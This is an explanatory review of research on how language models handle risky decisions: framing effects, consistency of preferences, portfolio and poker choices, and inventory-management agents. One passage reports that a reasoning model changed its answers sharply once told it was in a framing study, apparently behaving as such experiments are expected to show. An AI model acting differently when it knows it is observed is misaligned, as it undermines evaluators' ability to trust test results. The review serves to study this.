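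The 1992 estimates for prospect theory predict this switch, if estimates based on money also apply to lives. In the first version, saving 200 people has a value of 106 and the gamble has a value of 94, which favors the sure program. In the second, the sure deaths have a value of −195λ and the gamble has a value of −157λ, which favors the gamble. Because λ multiplies both losses, its size doesn't affect which option is favored, so a model with no loss aversion (a λ of 1) could still show this framing effect.

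### Advice about a friend's startup

In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 decisions about health, money, careers and legal disputes, which are closer to what people usually ask chatbots about than a choice between two programs. In one, the user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain version gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss version gives a 40% chance that it won't. Both end by asking what the user should do. A third, neutral version gives the probability of a positive outcome in plainer words. Each decision appeared with success probabilities of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%.

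Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain". The recommendation differed between the gain and loss versions in 32.4% of the 6,644 groups for which a model gave valid answers to all three versions. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation most often, in 63.3% of its groups. The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed theirs in 33.4% and 32.6% of groups. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which are newer but no longer current, each did so in about 23%.

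The model's answer switched between "yes" and "no" in only 42 groups (0.6%). In 1,301 groups, it went from uncertain in the gain version to "no" in the loss version. In another 681, it went from "yes" in the gain version to uncertain in the loss version. These two shifts make up 92% of all the changes, so when the advice changed, the loss wording nearly always made it less favorable.

The models also rated the same action as riskier in the loss version. Three people read 140 pairs of replies, without knowing which version each came from, and rated how risky each reply made the action sound. The loss replies averaged 3.51 out of 5, compared with 3.24 for the gain replies.

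### How much would have changed anyway?

Some of these changes might have come from randomness between runs rather than the frame. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues rewrote 32 of the decisions as more natural messages and had three of the models answer each version three times. Two replies to the same version disagreed 7.1% of the time, while a reply to the gain version and a reply to the loss version disagreed 34.3% of the time, so most of the disagreement between versions came from the frame.

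The experimenters set the temperature to zero, which keeps randomness low, so someone using a chatbot with ordinary settings would probably see more than 7% disagreement between runs. The models behind the average also differed widely. Gain and loss replies from the same run disagreed 14.1% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini. Gemini's rate was less than half its rate on the full set of decisions, so its sensitivity to the frame may depend on how the user phrases the request.

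### Writing both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues then put the probabilities into one standard form before the model saw them. For the startup, the rewriting works like this:

| | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wrote | 60% chance of a positive outcome | 40% chance of no positive outcome |
| What the model reads | 60% chance of a positive outcome, 40% chance of no positive outcome | 60% chance of a positive outcome, 40% chance of no positive outcome |

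Rewriting the messages cut the rate of changed recommendations from 34.2% to 6.7%, about the same as the rate of disagreement between repeated runs. A drop to about that level was almost inevitable, because the rewriting makes the two versions of each message identical, so any remaining disagreement is ordinary variation between runs. The rewriting removes the difference in framing without making the model less sensitive to framing.

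The rewriting is still useful. A company can apply it to users' messages without retraining the model, as long as its software can reliably find the probability and work out what it refers to. But the model's advice could be consistent and still be bad. The standard form also always puts the good outcome first, so the rewriting may simply put every message in the same frame. Reversing the order would test this.

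Zhang and colleagues also tried telling the models to identify both probabilities and ignore whether the message used positive or negative terms. This instruction tests whether a model can correct itself. It worked much less well, and the models still changed 22.8% of their recommendations.

### What a user's choice of words reveals

Someone who mentions the 40% chance of failure may be more worried about losing money than someone who mentions the 60% chance of success, and a good adviser would take that into account. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that a framing effect is evidence of irrationality only if the listener can't infer anything relevant from the speaker's choice of words. A speaker's choice between two logically equivalent statements can still give the listener relevant information.

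This objection is partly right about the advice experiment. The wording came from a template, so it revealed nothing about the user, but the model had no way to know that. The prompts also left out most of what a model would need to decide, including how much the startup would pay if it succeeded and how much the user would lose if it failed. The wording may have influenced what the model assumed about those amounts.

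If the prompt stated the payoffs, the model would have less to assume. Suppose success returns $20,000 and failure returns nothing. With a 60% chance of success, investing $8,000 gains $4,000 on average, and someone who cares only about the average should invest whenever the chance of success is above 40%. At 60%, even a user with logarithmic utility and $20,000 in savings should invest. A model can work out these answers equally well from either wording. Smolin and Wilder stated the payoffs in their prompts, and the strongest model whose thresholds they plotted showed little difference between their wordings.

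However, a user's implied worries can't easily explain why 22.8% of recommendations still changed with the wording after the model was told to ignore whether it was positive or negative. Repeated runs disagreed only a third as often. A cleaner test would be to tell the model that a computer had picked the wording at random.

The wording of the disease problem is ambiguous. "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, and "400 people will die" that at least 400 will die. On that reading, the sure program really is better in the first version. The psychologist David Mandel added the word "exactly" and found that the gap between the versions fell from 32 points to 16, but his sample was so small that the drop could easily be chance. In *Exactly*, Simmons and Nelson (2013) repeated the experiment with about two and a half times as many people and still found a strong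 framing effect, so the ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the human result.

### More information before the choice

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, November 2026) tested whether the frame matters less when a model can read more about its options. Its four problems are about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. In each, 600 units are at risk, the safe option keeps 200 of them, and the risky option keeps all or none. Two problems give the chance of keeping all 600 as one in three, and the other two give a range of 10% to 50%. Each problem has a gain version and a loss version.

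Before choosing, a model could open some of seven cards on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case. The limit was two, three or four cards, depending on the condition, and in another condition the model got no cards. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option in the gain versions than in the loss versions.

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
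|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, every model showed the usual human pattern. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 cases, but besides adding information, the cards could give a model both descriptions of the same outcome. For the outbreak, the card on benefits mentions 200 people saved and the card on the worst case mentions 400 not saved. A model that opened both cards read both descriptions, much as it would after Zhang and colleagues' rewriting.

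Most of the new facts also counted against the gamble. In the outbreak, for example, the risky program takes two weeks to work and has unknown side effects. The models already chose the safe option nearly every time in the gain versions, so anything that made it more attractive in the loss versions would narrow the gap between the two, even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. GPT-4o-mini is a puzzling exception, since its rate of choosing the safe option in the loss versions fell from 60% to 34% as its limit rose from two cards to four.

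The human comparison provides much weaker evidence. Chandramouli and Gernand had 198 students answer one version of each problem. The outbreak and fund problems always came first and were always worded as gains. The storm and wildfire problems always came last, when students were opening fewer cards, and were always worded as losses. When students had opened at most one card, they chose the safe option 69% of the time in the gain problems and 49% in the loss problems, but there was no clear gap when they had opened more. The difference could come from the topics, the order or fatigue as well as the wording, so it doesn't show that people are less sensitive to frames than the models.

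### Why forced choices reverse more often

Both experiments tested GPT-4o-mini. Its advice switched between "yes" and "no" in only 2.0% of groups, but its gap in the forced choice without cards was 60 points. These results are compatible because the two formats have different boundaries.

Suppose a model rates actions from 0 to 100 and, when it can answer "uncertain", says yes above 60 and no below 40. If loss wording lowers every rating by 10, an action at 65 falls to 55 and changes from yes to uncertain, while one at 45 falls to 35 and changes from uncertain to no. No action changes from yes to no, because that would take a drop of more than 20. If the model has to choose yes or no, with a single boundary at 50, an action at 55 falls to 45 and does change from yes to no.

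The disease problem and its imitations also give the two options equal or similar expected values, which makes a flip more likely because a slight effect of wording can decide the choice. Someone who delegates such a decision may therefore lose little expected value, even if the agent's choices differ greatly between the gain and loss wordings. In the advice experiment, a change from "uncertain" to "no" could stop a user from taking a worthwhile treatment, but the prompts don't contain enough information to determine how serious a mistake would be.

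### Reasoning models and lotteries

Gemini 2.5 Pro changed about a third of its advice when the frame changed, and it was also among the reasoning models that Ge and colleagues found insensitive to gains and losses in lotteries. But their loss lotteries change the outcomes themselves, not just the wording. A choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a sure 3,500 becomes a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a sure loss of 3,500.

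A model that compares expected values should take the gamble in the first lottery (4,000 against 3,500) and the sure loss in the second (−3,500 against −4,000). Ge and colleagues count this switch as consistent, so the reasoning models' success shows that they could handle the change of sign, but not that they would ignore a change of description. Comparing expected values also doesn't give an answer to the disease problem, because the averages are equal, or to the startup question, because the payoffs are missing.

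Chandramouli and Gernand did not test reasoning models, citing the lottery result. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gives some evidence about such models by presenting the disease problem to one, gpt-oss-120B, as a routine task. The model nearly always chose the sure option in both versions, and the rates differed by only 2 points.

A framing effect is hard to detect in a model that always picks the sure option. But when Bose added a sentence describing the model as skeptical and independent-minded, it chose the sure option only about half the time, and the gap between the gain and loss versions was still just 4 points. This is decent evidence that the framing did not affect one reasoning model's answers in a forced choice, though it comes from a single problem.

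### Models that have read about the experiment

The disease problem, like the classic questions that Bini and colleagues used, is in many textbooks, so a model might recognize it and answer as a human subject would.

When Bose told gpt-oss-120B that it was taking part in a study of framing, the gap between its choices under the gain and loss descriptions of the famous problem rose from 2 points to 62, close to the human result. For an invented problem about a logistics failure, the gap rose from 2 points to 79. If the model had been repeating the human percentages, the gap should have been larger for the famous problem than for the invented one. It may instead have learned what framing experiments are supposed to show and chosen accordingly.

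This casts some doubt on the large gaps in the six-model experiment. The prompts there told each model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", and all four problems kept the famous numbers 600, 200 and 400. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all of the gap that remained with cards came from the outbreak problem worded in terms of deaths. That might reflect the models' familiarity with the problem, or the mention of people dying. But without cards, every model also showed a gap of at least 23 points when the loss problems were about the storm and the wildfire, so memory of the disease story can't fully explain the gaps.

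The advice experiment is much less open to this objection, because its prompts read like ordinary questions and don't mention a study. Adding payoffs to those questions and varying how close each decision is to its threshold could show whether the frame affects reasoning models when they have enough information to decide.

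## Portfolio choices and the stability of a model's risk preference

A model whose choices don't depend on wording can still choose inconsistently across decisions. Economists test for this by having someone make many purchases at different prices, then checking whether any stable set of preferences could explain all of them. The test doesn't require stated probabilities and assumes almost nothing about what the chooser wants.

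### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a model has 100 points to spend before a coin toss. Each unit of asset A pays a dollar on heads, and each unit of asset B pays a dollar on tails. The model buys twice, at different prices:

| | Price of A | Price of B | Model buys | Cost of the other round's portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 1 | 2 | 20 A and 40 B | 80 |
| Round 2 | 2 | 1 | 40 A and 20 B | 80 |

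In round 1, the model spent all its points on the first portfolio, though it could have bought the second and had 20 points left for more of either asset. This suggests that it prefers the first portfolio. In round 2, it bought the second portfolio when it could have bought the first with points left over, which suggests the opposite preference. These preferences are inconsistent for anyone who prefers more money to less.

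The generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out contradictions like this one, including longer loops through several purchases. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that purchases satisfy GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains them all.

The efficiency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest fraction of every budget that can count as available without producing a contradiction. If the model above had only 80 points in each round, the other portfolio would cost its entire budget and the contradiction would disappear, so its index is 0.8. An index of 1 normally means no contradictions, and 0.95 means that the chooser wastes about 5% of its budget.

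### GPT-3.5's near-perfect score

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 purchases of this kind in each of 100 runs. The model's index averaged 0.998, compared with 0.980 for people, and 95 of the runs had no contradictions. A run without contradictions was unlikely to happen by chance, since 99.9% of simulated choosers that bought at random contradicted themselves at least once.

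The model's purchases fit a utility function close to the square root of the payoff. At round 1 prices, someone with that utility function would buy about 67 units of the cheap asset and 17 of the expensive one.

The index depended on how the choices were presented, though. It fell to 0.901 when the prompt gave prices as points per unit instead of units per point, and to 0.843 when the model had to pick from a list of 11 portfolios. People's indices fell less. With the reworded prices, the correlation between an asset's relative price and how much of it the model bought went from −0.984 to −0.053. The model had practically stopped responding to prices, even though an index of 0.901 may look like a small loss of efficiency.

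A test with two assets is also an easy one. Comparing purchases in pairs finds every contradiction when there are two assets, but with more assets, three or more purchases can form a contradictory loop even if no two of them contradict each other. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, expects richer tests to be more demanding, and cites 2025 work by Wen in which giving a model a role such as "economist" made its choices substantially less consistent.

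### Estimating a taste for risk from return and volatility

Buchanan and Foster (July 2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, estimated what models prefer. They asked twelve models to choose between two annual portfolios, each described by its expected return and standard deviation, which measures how far returns typically stray from the average. Each model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The twelve included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 31B, none of them in a reasoning mode.

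The researchers assumed that a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percent, has the value

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²)

If β is zero, only the expected return matters. The higher β is, the more return the model demands in exchange for risk. The value then determines the odds of choosing A over B:

ln[P(A)/P(B)] = κ × (V of A − V of B)

Here κ measures how decisively the model chooses. A model with a κ near zero chooses almost at random, whatever its β.

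For the seven open models, the researchers read the left-hand side directly from the output layer's scores for "A" and "B". For the other five, they asked each question 20 times and counted the answers. They also showed every pair in both orders to separate a preference for a portfolio from a preference for the first option.

All twelve estimates of β were positive, from about 0.003 to 0.011. To see what such differences mean, take a safer portfolio with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation, and a riskier one with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation. The safer one has a value of 5 − 125β and the riskier one 10 − 1,000β, so the riskier one is better when β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. The fitted formula gives these results for four of the models:

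| Model | β | Value of the safer portfolio | Value of the riskier portfolio | Chance of choosing the riskier one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 4.4 | 5.5 | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 4.5 | 6.0 | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 4.1 | 3.0 | 39% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 3.6 | −1.4 | 38% |

Someone who switched from GPT-4o mini to GPT-4o would therefore usually get the opposite portfolio from the same prompt. Ministral is far more risk-averse than GPT-4o but chooses the riskier portfolio about as often, because its κ is so low.

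### Six checks on the choices

Before interpreting β, Buchanan and Foster checked whether the models had preferences stable enough to measure. Each check has a maximum score of 1.

| Check | What the model should do | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Answer only with one of the listed letters | 0.758 to 1 |
| Monotonicity | Prefer a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 for every model |
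| Continuity | Pass through indifference as a portfolio gradually improves | 1 for every model |
| Transitivity | Prefer X to Z if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z | 0.857 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | Give two identical portfolios equal chances | 0 to 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Keep the same odds between two portfolios when a clearly worse third one appears | 0.122 to 0.920 |

The models always ranked an obviously better portfolio higher, and their rankings were rarely circular, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A. But ten of the twelve models scored below 0.3 on reflexivity, meaning that they strongly favored one of two identical portfolios because of its label or position.

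Buchanan and Foster argue that this does no economic harm, since either letter leads to the same portfolio. Their appendix shows that the bias also appears when the portfolios differ, although they write that it appears only when the portfolios are identical. Among the seven open models, position alone decided the choice in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was clearly better, in 14% of those with a trade-off between return and risk, and in 42% of those where the two portfolios had equal value for the model.

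Dividing the estimated effect of position by κ converts it to units of expected return. For Llama 3.1 70B, listing a fund first had about the same effect on the model's choice as raising the fund's expected return by 3.6 percentage points. That would be a very large advantage for a fund whose seller decided the order of the list.

The good scores for transitivity also come from averaging each model's preferences over both orders. A user normally sees one order, so a user could get less consistent choices than the scores suggest. Continuity is an easy check to pass, because it only requires the preference to switch somewhere between a less preferred portfolio and a more preferred one.

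The low independence scores also need careful interpretation, because the measure penalizes decisive models, whose odds are more extreme to begin with. A model scores 0.5 if the third portfolio triples its odds of choosing A over B, even if it preferred A all along. When the researchers trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same β but a κ of 1, 2 or 4, the copies scored 0.948, 0.857 and 0.496 respectively. Gemma 4's score of 0.122, the lowest of all, may therefore partly reflect its high κ.

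### Does β survive a change of prompt?

Some models' risk preference changes with the format of the prompt. When Buchanan and Foster presented the same figures more compactly, Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043, enough to reverse its preference between the two portfolios above. Llama 3.1 8B's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002, so the second most risk-averse of the twelve models became nearly risk-neutral. Gemma 4's β stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 in all three versions of the prompt.

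Asking the models for an explanation before the choice didn't help much. In the four small open models tested this way, β rose for two and fell for two, and the effect of position on the output scores grew in all four.

More recent models are much steadier on a simpler gamble. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (November 2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues offered models either a 50% chance of 20 tokens or a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens, and estimated the sure amount at which each model switched from the gamble. A risk-neutral chooser takes the gamble when the sure amount is 9 and is indifferent at 10. GPT-4.1 switched at 7.57, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49.

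The researchers then reworded the prompt in dozens of ways and swapped the order of the options. The switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly moved. Claude Opus 5's switching point moved by about one token when the order changed and by 1.5 when all the questions appeared together. The paper's figures measure spread, so they show that Opus 5 was less stable than the others, although the text calls it more stable. Opus 5 was also more risk-averse and more sensitive to what the gamble was about.

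Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are stable because they calculate expected value. That is easy for a coin flip over tokens, where the expected value is 10 however the question is worded. It's less clear that the models would be as stable when choosing between portfolios, where they have to decide how much return a given risk is worth.

### The same model as pilot, nurse and investor

A model's risk preference would be more useful to measure if it carried over from one task to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (Sun, Min and colleagues, July 2026) tested this with three tasks of the same structure. The model flew a drone through hidden winds, judged how urgently a patient needed care, or divided money among three assets. In each task, it rated the danger from 0 to 100 and made a decision, which the researchers placed on a five-step scale from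 cautious to aggressive. They then fitted a curve that predicts the decision from the danger rating, and used the curve's average height as the measure of the model's risk attitude.

Within a single task, most models were consistent. Each model faced identical situations 30 times. When its danger ratings were similar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made its most common decision 99.7% of the time, averaged over the tasks. Grok 4 was the least consistent, at 80.3% overall and 66% on the patient task. Qwen3-Max nearly always made the same decision at a given rating, but its ratings for identical drone flights varied widely. Repeating a question mainly measures the randomness in a model's answers, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model that is cautious as a nurse would also be cautious as a pilot.

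The evidence across tasks consists of how the six models ranked:

| Task | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3-Max | GPT-5.2 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Patients | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Investment | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

Rank 1 is the most cautious. Five models keep the same order relative to each other in all three tasks, but Grok is the most aggressive as a drone pilot and the most cautious as a nurse and as an investor. Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement across the tasks after excluding Grok. With all six models, the rank correlation between the drone task and each of the others is 0.33, which could easily be due to chance.

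Without Grok, the other five models rank in the same order on all three tasks. Dropping a model after seeing its results is usually a bad idea, but if the rankings were random, the chance of any five of the six models keeping the same order across the tasks would be at most 1 in 2,400. Still, a user can't know in advance which model will be the exception. An airline that had tested Grok only on the patient and investment tasks would have wrongly expected it to be very careful as a pilot.

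The ranking may also reflect how models use the danger scale. If two models make identical decisions but one always rates the danger 20 points higher, that model's decisions are bolder at any given rating, so the method labels it more aggressive. A habit of giving high ratings could easily carry over from decisions about drones to decisions about patients, and would look like a stable taste for risk. The models did not keep the same order across tasks when ranked by how sharply their decisions changed as the danger rating rose.

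People aren't especially consistent across tasks either. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) cites a large study in which people's behavior on different risk tasks was only weakly correlated. *Pure Risk* (2026) cites evidence that households are more risk-averse when insuring their homes than their cars. A model can be careful with patients and bold with money without being irrational, but a test in one domain may then not predict its behavior in another. Asking a model how it handles risk is a poor substitute for testing it, because earlier work mostly failed to link models' descriptions of their own risk-taking to what they did.

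### Six poker players

In poker, a model makes many risky decisions in a row against opponents. Also in July 2026, Rong, Huang and colleagues, in *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, had six models play no-limit Texas Hold'em in 30 sessions of 100 hands. They recorded how often each model chose to put chips in the pot before any shared cards appeared, excluding blinds, the forced bets that players post in turn.

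When each model played against copies of itself, GPT-5.4 entered about 45% of hands, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro entered about 18% to 23%. At tables with all six models, most kept their usual style, but GPT-5.4 entered even more hands and Gemini even fewer. GPT-5.4 won 31% of hands at the mixed tables and Gemini won 8%. Winning more hands doesn't show that GPT-5.4 played better, because the paper reports the average size of the wins but not of the losses.

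The researchers then raised the larger blind in steps from 10 chips to 200, while every player still started with 1,000. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cut back the most: the share of hands it entered fell by about 5 percentage points with each step. GPT-5.4 responded mainly by raising less often. Gemini's play barely changed, either in this test or when only its own stack shrank. Rong and colleagues point out that a model may look stable because it ignores signals that ought to matter.

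The models do play differently, but the data don't establish that these playing styles reflect risk preferences. A model that overestimates the strength of its cards will enter many hands even if it dislikes risk, and nobody asked the models how likely they thought they were to win. Folding also isn't a safe option like the sure amounts in lotteries, because a player who always folds keeps losing the blinds.

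### When a consistent preference is the wrong one

Suppose a model always picks the portfolio with the higher expected return, however the options are ordered or worded. Its choices are consistent, and its efficiency index is 1. Two people with $50,000 each ask it to choose between the safer and riskier portfolios from earlier. One is saving for retirement in 30 years, and the other needs the money for a house next year. If neither mentions these plans, the model picks the riskier portfolio for both.

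In a year when returns are one standard deviation below average, the riskier portfolio loses 20%, leaving $40,000, and the safer one loses 5%, leaving $47,500. If returns follow a bell curve, about one year in six is worse than that. The retirement saver can probably wait for the market to recover, but the other saver may lose the house. A very cautious model would be just as consistent, but the retirement saver would miss a lot of growth over 30 years.

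The tests can't detect this mismatch because they check whether some set of preferences fits the model's choices, without comparing those preferences to the user's. Andrews writes that a model can satisfy every axiom while its beliefs and its utility function "could be terrible". It can also do so with a sensible utility function that differs from the user's.

Consistency can make the mismatch worse. An erratic model would give some customers too much risk and others too little, while a consistent one pushes them all in the same direction. Buchanan and Foster note that when many people delegate to the same model, its default attitude to risk starts to affect how a whole market allocates resources. They also show that further training can move a model to a chosen β, but someone still has to find out which β the customer wants.

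## Acting on beliefs over many rounds in inventory management and games

Unlike a bet, which is over once the event happens, an order for stock arrives weeks later and changes how much it makes sense to order next time. If an agent's warehouse runs out of stock in week 10, the agent may have missed a rise in demand in week 6, noticed the rise but ordered too little, or ordered the right amount on a ship that was delayed outside a port.

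When an agent acts over many rounds, its best action depends on more than its stated probability and the payoffs. For example, the value of ordering 40 units today depends on what the agent will order next week, which depends on what it learns in the meantime. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) says that such an agent has to keep track of relevant information and anticipate how its actions affect later outcomes. Experimenters therefore need a record of the agent's beliefs and a good policy to compare its actions with, because a single decision threshold doesn't account for what the agent learns and does later.

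### Running an import business for 26 weeks

The STOCKTAKE benchmark, from July 2026, has both. The agent imports a product from Asia to Europe and tries to minimize total cost over 26 weeks. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Every missed sale costs $20, and every unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week. Ignoring shipping, an extra unit is worth holding for a week if the chance of needing it is above 1/21, or about 5%, so the agent should usually hold plenty of stock.

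Six conditions change over time: demand, the cheapest supplier's reliability, freight rates, congestion at the port, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. The agent sees only signs of them, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. It can order by sea, pay for faster air freight, fix the freight rate for some weeks, or buy an inspection or a report. The prompt gives the costs and rules but no advice on strategy. The agent has to write a few sentences of reasoning with each week's order.

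The benchmark compares the agent's costs with those of two programs. One ignores every warning sign and each week orders enough to bring the stock on hand and in transit up to about 93 units, which is four weeks of average demand plus 13 units for safety.

The other program, the reference policy, receives the same observations as the agent and uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities for each hidden condition. Suppose it knows that the canal is on watch, a state from which a real closure has a 50% chance and a false alarm 20%. Either one makes ship traffic collapse in the same way for a week. After a collapse, the chance of a real closure is therefore

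0.5/(0.5 + 0.2) ≈ 71%

A week later, traffic recovers if the alarm was false and stays low if it was real. The program therefore has to weigh the information it would gain by waiting against the cost of a late order. It simulates about 200 possible futures from its current probabilities, estimates the cost of each option on a short list, and picks the cheapest.

The agent's skill score is

skill = (cost of the simple program − agent's cost)/(cost of the simple program − cost of the reference policy)

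In one scenario, the simple program, which ignores the signs, spent $9,101, the reference policy spent $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Compared with the simple program, Claude saved $562 and the reference policy saved $2,169, so Claude's skill score was 562/2,169, or 0.26. A score of 0 means doing no better than the simple program, and 1 means matching the reference policy. Scores can fall outside that range, and 33 of the 196 scored runs beat the reference policy.

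The comparison is fairer than one with a program that sees the hidden conditions, but it still favors the reference policy, which knows the exact probability of each change. The agent's prompt describes these probabilities only in words.

### Noticing trouble and still losing money

To measure beliefs, the developers had GPT-5-mini read each week's reasoning and list the conditions the agent described as current problems. The detection lag is the number of weeks between the start of a problem and the first time the agent names it. The knowing-doing rate is the share of weeks with a correctly named problem in which the agent still ran short of stock, so a higher rate is worse.

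Each model played 50 scenarios once:

| Model | Problems named | Average detection lag | Average skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the simple program | Knowing-doing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 weeks | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 weeks | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 weeks | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
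| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84% | 0.32 weeks | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

The models named problems about equally often and quickly, but their costs differed greatly. DeepSeek beat the simple program in more than half of its runs, but a few very bad runs worsened its average. The developers conclude that the failures come mostly from control (choosing actions) rather than from inference.

That conclusion needs a stronger test of inference. The detection measures ignore false alarms, so a model that reported all six conditions every week would be counted as detecting every problem without delay. Grok and DeepSeek had the shortest lags and the worst average scores, as one might expect if they reported problems too readily. The measures also don't show how long a model expects a problem to last. A congested port has an 85% chance of staying congested for another week, up to a limit of eight weeks.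 If an agent correctly reports the congestion but expects it to clear in a few days, the measures would miss that false belief. Asking each week for the probability that the port will be clear in three weeks would help separate the two kinds of failure.

The knowing-doing rate is even harder to interpret. All four models ran short more often in the problem weeks they diagnosed than in those they missed, probably because severe problems are easier to notice and more likely to cause shortages. Claude ran short in 34% of the problem weeks it diagnosed and 19% of those it missed. The rate also doesn't measure overspending. Grok had the lowest knowing-doing rate of the four, but it would have saved money in most scenarios by ignoring the signs.

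### From a diagnosis to an order

In the scenario where Claude scored 0.26, the port is congested from week 17 to 24, and demand rises to about 30 units a week from week 20. In week 16, Claude saw that ships were waiting ten days for a berth. It wrote that congestion had spiked, skipped that week's sea order, and planned to reassess "once conditions hopefully ease". Its later sea orders were held up at the port.

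By week 22, Claude had no stock. It noted that 104 units were in transit, called them four to five weeks of cover, and ordered nothing. It ended each of weeks 21 to 24 with no stock, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The developers describe this as freezing, because Claude was counting on units delayed by the congestion it had already diagnosed.

Claude's reasoning was poor, but ordering nothing by sea in week 22 was probably right. A sea order takes at least three weeks, so it couldn't have arrived before week 25, when the port cleared and the trapped units landed anyway. Only two weeks of sales were left, or about 60 units. Air freight avoids the port and arrives in a week, but it cost $15 a unit and was limited to 20 units a week, so it could have saved at most $100 a week in missed sales. Most of the damage had probably been done earlier, so it's easy to blame the wrong decision even when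 the agent's reasoning and the hidden conditions are both on record.

DeepSeek made the opposite mistake when the canal closed for two weeks. It identified the closure immediately, fixed its freight rate for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units. It already had 117 units in transit, enough for nearly six weeks of normal demand. The canal soon reopened, but the costs continued, and DeepSeek finished with a skill of −1.45.

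The developers also fault GPT-5.4 for underusing its options, such as never buying an inspection in 63% of the scenarios where defective goods arrived. But inspections were rarely worth buying. At the worst quality level, 6% of units are defective, which is 1.2 units in a batch of 20. An inspection costs $40 and rescues about 70% of those, or 0.84 units. Each rescued unit saves $15 of rework and at most one $20 missed sale, so the inspection saves at most about $29. GPT-5.4 could therefore identify the problem and still be right not to buy an inspection.

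*RetailBench* (2026), which has agents run a simulated store, also found that long-run failures came from more than poor individual decisions. Agents sometimes made reasonable choices but didn't follow up on the delayed consequences or revise their plans after feedback.

### Reading a belief from internal activity

A simpler game lets researchers check a single choice against a belief. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three kinds of game, including a version of poker. The clearest results come from a game where two players choose A or B at the same time. The opponent plays A with a fixed probability, which the model has to estimate from up to 30 earlier rounds.

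Suppose a model earns 8 points for playing A if its opponent also plays A and 2 points otherwise, while B always earns 5. If the model assigns a 60% probability to the opponent playing A, its expected score from A is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 points. This is more than the 5 points from B, so A is its best response.

The researchers asked the model to state its belief in words, and they also read the belief from the model's internal activity, the long lists of numbers that its layers produce while it processes the prompt. They recorded this activity just before the model chose in thousands of games. They then trained a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of the numbers into a probability that the opponent plays A. They trained it on opponents whose true probabilities they knew and ran the final test on games not used in training.

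The probes were more accurate than the models' written answers on four of five tasks across the three games. But the probes had learned from correct answers and the models had not, so this doesn't show that the models held more accurate beliefs than they stated. A similar formula that used only the game's history and payoffs estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probes. On harder tasks, such as working out which of two types of opponent the model faced, the formula did no better than chance and the probes were much more accurate, so the models' internal activity contained more than a copy of the history.

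### Best responses that the models didn't choose

In about 95% of the two-action games, always choosing the best response to the belief read by the probe would have earned more than the model's own play. The models may have chosen the worse action less often than that, because Sobotka and colleagues scored the probabilities that a model gave to both actions. A model that gave the better action a 99% probability would still earn slightly less than one that always chose it.

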